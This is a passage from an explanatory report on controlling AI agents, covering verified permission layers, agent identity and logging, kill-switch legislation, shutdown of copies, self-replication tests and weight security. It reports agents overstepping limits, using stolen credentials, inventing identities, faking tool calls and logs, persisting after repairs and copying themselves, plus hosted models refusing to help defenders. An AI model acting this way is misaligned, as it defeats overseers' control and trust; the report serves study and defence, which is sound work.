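In state *s*, the model requests action *a*. The layer responds with event *e*, which may be a refusal, and moves to state *s′*. The policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) on each step, and the proof shows that every step of every possible sequence of actions satisfies it. A more capable or more hostile model could only choose a different sequence, which the proof already covers.

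A limit on the number of steps shows why this can be feasible. Suppose the layer counts the steps it permits, starting from zero, and blocks further steps once the count reaches 100. The count can never exceed 100, whatever the model requests, and we can verify this without knowing the model's goals or whether it would have stopped by itself.

Moon and Varshney proved three rules of this kind for PocketFlow, a small agent framework. An agent can read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. AI models wrote the formal descriptions and proofs, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified them.

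A proof can be valid but prove the wrong thing. In one experiment, the AI-written description left out the effect that the safety rule was meant to cover, so the rule was trivially true. It passed all three quality checks as well as Dafny's. People therefore still need to check that the rule describes the danger they care about.

The guarantee also assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified layer. A flaw in the operating system or an open network connection would break this assumption, so Moon and Varshney recommend adding a sandbox. Sidik and Rokach found a similar gap in one agent program, whose built-in shell ran commands without passing them through AgentWarden.

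A general-purpose shell weakens the guarantee even when its commands pass through the layer. A proof could show that the coding agent used only approved tools, but if the shell is one of them, the proof would not cover what its commands did. The operator could replace the shell with narrower tools, such as one that edits project files and another that runs the tests. The test tool would still be broad, because it executes code that the agent may have just written. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who openly accept this kind of trade-off in their designs, which gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

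### Harm from permitted actions

An agent can do harm without breaking any rule. OpenAI's agents were allowed to store files on the package service, and they used it as a message board. A policy can forbid an agent from restarting a server more than twice, but that limit does not prevent an unwise first restart. Rules about actions also do not cover whether what an agent writes is true, so a permitted report can mislead its reader.

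Harmless steps can add up to a harmful result, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call an unsafe action chain in *From Thinker to Society*. For example, an agent might be allowed to read customer records, write summaries and email a business partner, although nobody meant it to send the partner a summary of the records. CaMeL's labels could catch this case, because the summary would inherit the restrictions on the records. Labels would not help with a pull request that contains a subtle fault, because the agent has permission to open it. Podala Narasimha concludes that the only control left is the quality of its review.

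## Identifying agents and recording what they do

An operator can know exactly what its agent is allowed to do, but the owner of a website that the agent visits doesn't have this information. When the coding agent downloads a package, the registry's logs show only a network address and perhaps a login. If something goes wrong, the registry's staff need to know which system contacted them, who runs it, who authorized it to act and whom to call.

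Even large companies struggle to find this out. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed days to trace the July break-in to OpenAI's own agents.

### Early proposals

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) assesses three measures. An agent identifier shows the other party whether it is dealing with an AI agent, and which one. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen, and an activity log records them for later review.

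Identifiers extend the older idea of a watermark, a hidden mark in AI-generated text or images. An identifier can accompany any action, including a call to an outside service. A watermark can't be used when an agent deletes a file or makes a payment, because there is no generated text or image to mark.

Chan and colleagues compared versions of each measure by how informative and how intrusive they are. More informative versions are often more intrusive. For example, a log that records only the time of each email protects the privacy of the people who wrote them, but it cannot show what leaked.

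*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) proposed that identifiers also indicate which developer is accountable. The coding agent's identifier would then name the company that made the model. But a registry with a complaint would usually want to reach the company running the agent first, since that company can stop the session and knows what it asked the agent to do.

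### Signed credentials

An identifier alone proves little, because any program can send any name. A digital signature lets a website check the identifier. The operator creates a private key and a matching public key, which it publishes. Its software signs each request with the private key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature, but cannot use it to create one. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the private key, so it identifies the operator only if the operator has kept that key secret.

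The OAuth 2.0 standard can establish that an agent may act for a particular person, which a signature does not show. The user logs in to the service directly and approves the agent's access, so the agent never sees the user's password. The service gives the agent a token, a string of characters that permits certain actions, ideally for a short time. The service can also record the agent and the user separately.

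Ordinary tokens work for anyone who holds them. NIST's August post *Back to the Future* (2026) warns that people often give agents long-lived tokens and leave the tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. The DPoP protocol reduces the danger by tying each token to a private key, so a thief needs both. In September, NIST (2026) published its final guidance on protecting tokens.

Much of this technology already exists, but people skip it because giving an agent their own password is faster. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that a team sets up in a hurry with an existing account. The agent places orders beyond its authority and changes suppliers' bank details. Investigators then have to piece together chat records, prompt fragments and tool logs, because none of them clearly shows what happened by itself.

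### NIST's project on agent identity

In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a NIST project to apply existing login standards to agents, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked industry whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, how to link its actions to a person's authorisation, and how to protect its logs from tampering. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST received over 600 formal responses.

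NIST has since released a summary of the responses and a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In November it was still collecting comments on a rolling basis, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's applied cybersecurity centre, NCCoE. (Some US government documents now use "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI".) NIST plans to produce a practical guide with worked examples.

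The first phase covers agents inside organisations, where the same organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues explicitly leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which are the ones that concern website owners. Starting inside organisations seems reasonable, because companies can adopt the standards without waiting for everyone else. But this scope means the project will not soon help a registry identify a stranger's agent.

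Consumer agents are even harder to identify. NIST notes that a business may be unable to tell an agent from a human customer if the customer has given the agent their password. Work on credentials that would tie a consumer's agent to its user is at an early stage.

### Reconstructing what the coding agent did

Suppose the coding agent finishes its update, and the next day the project's private settings appear on a public website. The mail server's log shows that the agent's account emailed them to an outside address at 10:42, and it records the session number. An investigator can use that number to find the harness's log of the session, which contains the developer's request, the model version, everything the model read, and each tool call and its result. This log shows that the agent opened a stranger's message asking for the settings just before it sent the email. The gateway's log shows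 which rule let the email through.

The stranger's message affects how the company should classify the event. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. An action caused by prompt injection does not count, because an attacker instructed it. Without the stranger's message, the same email might have been a control incident, and the company would have needed to investigate the model itself. An investigator needs a record of what the agent read to tell the two cases apart.

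Many companies do not keep such records. In slides on preparing for incidents, Amazon Web Services (2026) reports that customers lack logs of prompts and outputs, histories of model versions, and traces of agents' decisions. Customers cannot create these records after an incident.

Suppose the agent also found a colleague's password in a file and used it to change another team's code. The service that hosts the code would record the colleague as the author of the change.

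| Question | If the agent used its own credential | If it used the colleague's password |
|---|---|---|
| Who changed the code? | The agent, in a numbered session | Apparently the colleague |
| Who authorised the session? | The developer who started it | No record at the service |
| Was an agent involved? | Yes | Unclear |
| Which access should the company revoke? | The agent's credential | The colleague's password, and any others the agent found |

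The harness's log might still show the agent reading the password file, so the company could work out what happened by comparing the two logs. The service could not, because it has only its own log. NIST raises a similar problem with agents that run on a developer's own computer under the developer's account, because the records then don't show whether the developer or the agent took an action.

A log also has to be accurate. METR found faked tool calls in OpenAI's transcripts, which is a reason to have software outside the agent's control write the log. Operators can make later changes to the log detectable by chaining its entries. Each entry gets a code *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), where *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous code, and *H* is a function that gives a different result if anything in its input changes. Altering an old entry changes its code and every code after it, so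 anyone who kept a copy of the latest code can detect the change. Chaining does not help if an entry was false when the software wrote it.

Records of human approval have a similar limit, because a reflexive click on "allow" looks the same in the log as a considered one.

### Registers of deployed agents

A register lists the agents in use and who is responsible for each. Amazon Web Services advises companies to assign a human owner to every account that belongs to software, and to plan how to revoke the account. NIST reports that many vendors are building agent registries for businesses. In August, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, called for digital IDs for agents and said that federal agencies do not yet share a system for identifying agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

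These registers mainly help the organisations that keep them. A website owner would need a public register. Listing every running agent in one would be impractical, because a coding agent may start several subagents that last only minutes. A register of operators seems more feasible. It could list each operator's public key and emergency contact, so that a website owner could check a signature and know whom to call.

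The joint US guidance recommends that organisations that train or test agents set up channels for reports from affected outsiders. The guidance is voluntary, and Parnes (2026) objects that it leaves victims dangerously exposed, in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* A reporting channel is of little use to a victim who does not know whose agent broke in. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests that companies plan for a breach caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom they would call and what evidence they would request.

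### Whether detection has fallen behind

After the summer's incidents, AI developers moved quickly to lock down their test environments. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an essay for the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues that stronger containment is not enough, because people cannot contain or control what they cannot see, and the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

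The incidents mostly support Verma, since several went unnoticed for weeks or months. In practice, containment also depends on detection, because an operator who never looks for holes in a sandbox may wrongly assume it is sound. But much of the evidence already existed. Anthropic found its incidents in old transcripts, and OpenAI's staff had received an alert. Part of the problem was that nobody read the records or acted on them, and collecting more data would not fix that.

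Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. At five minutes each, reading them would have taken people about 770,000 hours, or nearly 400 people working full-time for a year. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to record their own activities in detail, which arguably makes them easier to follow than human agents, but that they act too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring to work.

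An agent that misuses legitimate access is especially hard to spot. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told NIST that such an agent would be "entirely invisible to conventional detection mechanisms". Its access is authorised, it has no colleagues to notice odd behaviour, and it can gather data and credentials without breaking a rule at any step. "Entirely" is probably too strong, since ordinary network monitoring caught the UK AI Security Institute's agents, which also had authorised internet access.

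Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that an organisation may suspend far more of its systems than necessary if it cannot tell how far an incident extends.

### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

Most of these measures assume that one organisation can see the whole event. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent. Several organisations may put their agents on a shared platform with agreed rules, but none of them controls the whole system. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. They find that failures can emerge between agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach them.

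For example, the coding agent might blame a failed test on the new date library and email a bug report to its maintainers, although the fault is in its own company's code. The maintainers' agent changes the library to correct the supposed bug. Other companies' agents install the new version, and their software starts giving wrong dates. Each organisation's log shows a sensible step, and investigators would need logs from all of them to trace the damage back to the mistaken report.

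One partial remedy is to pass information along with the work. NIST describes a proposed standard, Transaction Tokens, that would carry details of who authorised a task through a chain of people and agents, and help narrow each agent's permissions as the task is passed on. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) treats such chains as a use case, along with agents that act for several users at once, where more than one person may have authorised an action. But tokens follow delegated authority, so they would not have tracked the mistake in the date library example from one organisation to another, because it spread through an ordinary email and a software update without anyone delegating work outside their own organisation.

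Testing has the same gap. SIPRI found in 2025 that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to test how their agents interact with those of other laboratories, and it proposed neutral sandboxes for such tests. These tests might reveal some of these failures in advance, but they could cover only a small fraction of the combinations of agents that occur on the internet.

### Objections and replies

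Critics can object that identifying agents and recording what they do amounts to surveillance. A useful log of the coding agent includes the developer's requests and every email the agent opened, many of them from people who never agreed to have their messages recorded. Logs of personal agents would reveal much more. Chan and colleagues discuss the implications for privacy and the concentration of power.

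A website needs to know who operates an agent, but not who is using it. It could receive the operator's name and a session number. The operator would keep the user's name and the full log, and disclose them only when there is evidence of harm. This protects users' privacy from websites but not from the operator, so it would also require limits on how long operators keep logs and who may search them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* notes that researchers have protected privacy by studying agents on test tasks, but these tasks reveal less about how people use agents in practice.

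A second drawback is the burden on small developers. A large company can hire people to manage keys and store logs, but someone who shares a free agent as a hobby may not be able to. If major websites admitted only agents from registered operators, they could also entrench the biggest firms. Existing standards reduce the work, and hosting companies could issue credentials automatically. Ease of use matters because NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy. Requirements could also depend on what an agent does, so that an agent limited to reading public pages would need no registration. Nobody can estimate the remaining burden well until there is a standard to comply with.

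A harder objection to answer is that criminals will not register their agents, so identification will cover only those who comply. Websites could give unidentified visitors less access, for example by letting them read pages but not publish packages. However, websites cannot always tell agents from people, so this rule would also restrict people who want to stay anonymous.

Identification could still help with accidents, and most of the organisations behind the 2026 incidents would probably have complied. But their agents might not have identified themselves. The UK institute's agents invented false identities, and OpenAI's used stolen credentials. An operator's gateway could sign outgoing traffic whatever the model does, but only the traffic that passes through it.

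Knowing an agent's real identity does not settle whether to trust it. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the web's new identity layer will let websites identify a visitor but not determine whether to let it in. The coding agent would have presented a valid credential while sending the settings to a stranger. Websites therefore still have to limit what even identified visitors can do.

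## Shutdown, and copies outside the developer's reach

Once investigators know whose agent is doing harm, somebody has to stop it. This is easiest when the model runs only on its developer's machines, which the developer can turn off, and much harder when a copy is running somewhere else.

### Stopping a model inside one company

OpenAI's response in July 2026 was of the easier kind. OpenAI reports that in the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also began blocking all ExploitGym runs.

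Shutting down the models took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using that family of research models was off, and they had locked down the weights. On July 25, OpenAI halted all training and inference (running a model to get outputs) for the research model and for models derived from it. On July 29, it shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) that received little traffic and that staff had only just identified.

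The process took ten days from the first alert. Poor record-keeping probably explains more of the delay than any resistance by the models. A laboratory saves many versions of a model in many places, and it can switch off only the ones it knows about.

Getting people to decide on a shutdown can be harder than giving them the means to carry it out. OpenAI's staff could have ended the run on June 27 and chose not to. The company now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Automatic shutdown makes sense for tests, where a false alarm wastes some computing time, but it is riskier for products that customers rely on, because a false alarm could interrupt work at a hospital or bank.

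### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US government has already forced a shutdown, though it had no procedure designed for doing so. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order led to a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by Alan Rozenshtein. Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it.

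Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, similarly writes that officials had to improvise with a trade tool that offered no option between inaction and a global shutdown. On July 23, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop a model's inference, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the model down. It covers a model if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 90 days and update the definitions every year.

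The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
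- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order has to be proportionate, so it could suspend one account or shut down the whole model. The company would have to carry it out, preserve the weights and records, tell users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which CISA would then check.

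A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the company got any answer. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The bill also does not require a judge to approve the order beforehand.

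A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The smallest covered company would earn about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the maximum fine would be roughly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company earning more than about $7.3 billion a year from the model, the fine would be less than a day's revenue. The government could also take such a company to court.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a separate bill that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. Senators in both parties expected no AI bill to move then, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill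 switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

### Objections to the bill

In *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, Luke O'Grady (2026) objects that a required kill switch is a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to use. O'Grady compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip developed by the US National Security Agency in 1993 that gave the government guaranteed access to communications. Within a year, researchers found a flaw in that access.

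The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it looks, because the chip built government access into other people's devices, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can already turn it off. Under the bill, the government would send the company an order and the company would carry it out. But a fast, central control is a valuable target for an intruder or a disgruntled employee, and the damage from misusing it grows as more services depend on the model. The bill directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to switch dependent services to a backup or an earlier model.

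The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its controllers out. It argues that a kill switch would not fix this problem and would add new dangers to infrastructure. A switch that depends on those passwords would fail, but one that cuts power to the servers might still work, so the objection is partly about how engineers build the switch.

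Others worry about the power it gives officials. Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, warns of serious harm to competition and security. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that proposals for kill switches leave dangerously unclear who may use them, what they shut off and when. This bill is clear about who may use them but much less clear about when, because three of its four triggers require neither harm nor a minimum level of seriousness. One trigger is an agent pursuing a goal its operator did not intend, which, read literally, includes a coding agent that edits a test to make it pass. The proportionality requirement limits what an official could order in response, but a narrower definition would be safer.

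O'Grady also argues that computing power and revenue are poor measures of danger. A new company's model could be very good at hacking before the company had any revenue. The yearly update of the definitions could correct this, but probably only after the first incident.

The bill might not have covered the attack that came just before it. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test, mostly using a model the company did not offer to customers. A lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test once they were on Hugging Face's servers, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was a commercial product. Congress could settle this by ending the exemption as soon as an agent affects anyone outside the test.

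Foreign customers may also distrust models that the US government can shut down. The events of June 12 suggest that they already have reason to, even without the bill.

### When someone else runs the model

A developer's kill switch cannot stop a copy on a machine that the developer doesn't control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes a plausible case. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's weights, adapts the model for cybersecurity work, and runs it on leased machines in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations and gives its operator false logs. The licence lets the developer restrict what the firm may build but gives the developer no way to turn the agent off.

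The paper sets out six responses, from the least to the most disruptive, and a reason why each might fail:

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer or operator | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's machines |
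| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach it |
| Force networks to disconnect it | Internet and data centre companies | Many firms must act, and one missed route is enough |
| Cut the electricity | Utility or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials could not lawfully cut a data centre's electricity quickly enough. If the companies involved would not act, the realistic route would be a court order. In two recent events, backup generators kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. The paper argues that current proposals concentrate on who may decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

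The analysis covers agents that cannot quickly set themselves up elsewhere. If an agent can move before people find it and order a shutdown, cutting power at one site probably won't stop it.

### What a copy needs

To keep running without its developer, a copy needs four things.

Running a copy outside the developer's reach requires the model's weights, which are easy to get for an open-weight model. For a closed model, the agent would have to copy a heavily guarded file out of the developer's systems, or someone would have to steal it.

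A copy outside the developer's reach needs computing power to run. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. The largest models need several linked servers. But running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more sites could host a copy than could have trained the original.

A copy outside the developer's reach also needs money or stolen access to servers. If a suitable server rented for $10 an hour, for example, each copy would have to earn or steal about $88,000 a year to pay for it. Using someone else's servers without permission avoids the bill but gives the owner a reason to look for the intruder.

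Finally, a copy has to survive takedowns, either by noticing when a host is about to remove it or by leaving behind something from which it can restart. Takashita counted six channels through which a coding agent could carry on after losing its working context. None of them was the network, so disconnecting the machine would not have removed any of them.

### Tests of self-replication

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University built agents on two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They told each agent to copy itself and counted a trial as a success if a separate copy was running. The Llama agent succeeded in 50% of trials and the Qwen agent in 90%.

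Takashita cites this result as showing that current systems can copy themselves. It did show that, but under very favourable conditions. The agent already had everything a copy needs, including the weights and suitable hardware, and nobody was trying to stop it. The experiment tested only whether an agent could start a second copy, which is routine work for a system administrator.

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested more of the steps, with 20 families of tasks covering obtaining resources, copying weights out of a system, running on new machines, and persisting there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of solving a task within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine families. Models could rent cloud machines and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with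 identity checks and with keeping a copy running reliably.

The institute concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. It had tested the steps separately, and an agent that usually succeeds at each step can still fail to complete them all. For example, an agent with a 70% chance of success at each of four independent steps has a 24% chance of completing all four. An agent that can retry a failed step will do better, unless the failure gets it caught.

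Those models are now old. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists self-replication, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown among the risks of autonomous agents. It catalogues 40 safety benchmarks and finds that most run in constrained sandboxes, and that a test's realism affects how safe a model appears. This is a particular problem for self-replication, because a fully realistic test would mean releasing a copy that might survive.

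The attack on Hugging Face gives more recent evidence about some of the steps, from real systems with real defenders. OpenAI's agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers, and it checked for new commands every five seconds. But the agents issuing those commands ran on models inside OpenAI, so stopping the models would leave such a program without new commands. The servers also may not have had the chips to run a large model, since they were built to process datasets.

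| Step | Pan and colleagues (2024) | RepliBench (2025) | OpenAI's agents (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the weights | Assumed | Tested against simple security | Not shown: the models ran at OpenAI |
| Get computing power | Assumed | Tested: models could rent machines | Ran code on other organisations' servers |
| Get money or access | Assumed | Tested: identity checks were an obstacle | Used exposed and stolen credentials |
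| Start a working copy | Tested: 50% and 90% success | Tested | Not shown: ran control programs |
| Survive takedowns | Not tested | Tested: models did poorly | Regained access to OpenAI's package service after a repair |

The incident makes the middle steps look easier than they did in 2025. It provides little evidence about whether an agent could get a frontier model's weights past strong security. That is probably still the hardest step for closed models, but an agent built on an open-weight model can skip it.

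### When copies outgrow removals

Whether a few copies become many depends on how fast they multiply and how fast people remove them. Suppose each copy makes new ones at a rate of *r* per day, and defenders remove each copy at a rate of *d* per day. Starting from *N*₀ copies, the expected number after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × *e*^((*r* − *d*)*t*).

A copy lasts 1/*d* days on average, so it makes an average of *r*/*d* new copies before defenders remove it. The number of copies therefore grows if *r* is greater than *d* and shrinks if *r* is smaller.

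Both cases below are invented for illustration. Each starts with 100 copies, and each copy makes a new one every five days on average, so *r* is 0.2.

In the first case, defenders remove a copy after four days on average, so *d* is 0.25. Each copy makes 0.8 successors. About 22 copies remain after 30 days and five after 60.

In the second case, removal takes ten days, so *d* is 0.1 and each copy makes two successors. The number of copies doubles about every seven days, reaching roughly 2,000 after 30 days and 40,000 after 60.

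The two cases differ only in how quickly the agents are removed. For comparison, OpenAI took 11 days to notice its agents after they got back online on July 8, and the UK institute took about three days to notice its own. A copy that reproduced every five days would multiply if it were removed after 11 days, but die out if it were removed after three. Those agents were inside their operators' own test systems, though, and a copy on a stranger's server could take longer to find.

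Chance also matters when there are few copies. In the second case, a single copy and all its descendants still have a 50% chance (*d*/*r*) of dying out, because defenders may remove the first copy before it reproduces. With ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in 1,000. Removing a copy early therefore does much more to stop the spread than removing one later.

The model leaves out a great deal. Growth would slow as copies ran out of suitable machines or money. Removal could speed up once defenders knew what to look for, or slow down if there were too many copies for them to handle. A flaw shared by every copy could let defenders remove them all at once.

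### Identity checks and coordinated takedowns

Cloud providers could slow reproduction by checking who their customers are. In the example above where the number of copies grows, halving the rate to one new copy every ten days would stop the growth. The RepliBench results suggest that these checks were a real barrier to 2025 models.

Stolen accounts weaken these checks because the real owner has already passed them. In the scenario from Colgan and colleagues, the agent conceals itself by using its operator's verified billing account. An agent can also look for a provider with looser checks, much as Claude Mythos 5 found a free email service after failing to pay for a phone number. Providers would therefore need to keep checking after an account opens, for example by contacting the owner when a quiet account suddenly rents many AI chips. Basing checks on unusual activity would also put less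 of the burden on small customers who have done nothing odd.

Identity checks also take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy. Requiring them only for machines that can run large models would affect fewer people than requiring them for every web server, but it would miss copies of smaller models.

Coordinated takedowns are meant to raise the removal rate. Providers would share signs of a copy, such as an account it uses or a server it contacts, and together remove all the copies they could find. OpenAI and Hugging Face did a small version of this when they compared stolen credentials, but not until four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

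A single round of removals is rarely enough. If defenders removed 90% of the 2,000 copies in the growing case and then returned to their old pace, the remaining 200 would grow back to 2,000 in about 23 days. Defenders would have to keep removing copies faster than new ones appeared, including in countries whose providers or governments did not want to help.

### Last-resort options

If copies spread around the world and ordinary takedowns failed, governments might consider far more destructive measures. In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer examined three: an electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and another AI built to fight the rogue one.

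A nuclear weapon detonated at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a large area. Stopping copies on several continents would take several detonations, which would also damage equipment that hospitals, water systems and emergency services need. Another nuclear state might mistake the detonations for an attack. Copies on shielded or distant machines could survive.

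Shutting down the internet would destroy less equipment, but many governments and companies would have to act together. Payments, deliveries and medical services would suffer within hours. Copies could keep running on the machines they were already on and resume contact when the network returned. A shutdown would also hinder the people trying to find the copies. Similarly, sites that disconnected during the Morris worm outbreak missed news of the repair.

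A specialised AI could search for rogue copies and disable them, or spread widely enough to take the computing power they need. This might do the least damage of the three options if it worked. But the specialised AI would have to enter computers without their owners' permission and persist there against a capable opponent. Its developers would need a reliable way to shut it down, and the rogue AI would have a strong incentive to exploit its flaws. Vermeer found none of the three options dependable.

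## Restricting access to weights, capabilities and chips

None of these last resorts is dependable, so developers and governments have good reason to keep dangerous models from spreading. Someone who wants a model's capabilities can steal its weights, pay to use it, train another model on its outputs, or build an equally capable model independently. Sometimes they can simply download a similar model whose developer has published the weights. Blocking one route does little to block the others, so a company might guard its weights well and still see a rival offer the same capability a few months later.

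### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model and can use it without the developer's monitoring or account bans. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should withstand.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
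|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

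The report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely guarded systems and letting fewer people access them. According to the report, SL5 was not achievable at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Developers can also limit how fast data leaves those systems, which slows theft because weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At 10 megabits per second, copying it out would take about nine days, which gives the security team time to notice.

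In May 2025, Anthropic said that new protections for its most capable models should stop most non-state attackers, though it excluded sophisticated insiders from this claim. That is roughly level SL3 on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the RAND levels as targets. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had tightened security around their most capable models, but they did not name a level.

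A company aiming for SL3 now has to treat its own models, as well as its staff, as possible insider threats. OpenAI's agents read stored secrets in July, though there is no report that they took any weights.

The developer bears most of the burden of weight security, including slower research, because staff can no longer copy a model to whichever machine is convenient. The protection also becomes less valuable over time. If an equally capable open-weight model will appear in six months, someone who steals the weights today gets that capability only six months early.

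### Paid access and staged release

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can choose who uses the model and for what. It can check customers' identities and release the model in stages, starting with a small group.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, and Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. By June, a growing list of financial firms had access, according to the regulatory news service MLex. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme verifies the identity of security professionals, then lets them use OpenAI's models with fewer restrictions on hacking-related work. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would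 get its strongest cybersecurity capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

These checks should stop casual misuse and deter criminals who don't want to identify themselves. They work less well against someone who has stolen a trusted customer's account, or who works for a trusted customer.

Much of the burden falls on defenders who are not on the list. A small security company, a hospital abroad or a volunteer who maintains open-source software may face the same attackers as a large bank but wait months longer for the same tools. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when hosted models refused to help it analyse the attack.

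### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation lets a company copy a strong model's skills without copying its weights, by sending the model many questions and training its own model to give similar answers. For agents, the most useful outputs are probably complete records of long tasks, with every tool call and correction, because they show how to work through a problem as well as the result.

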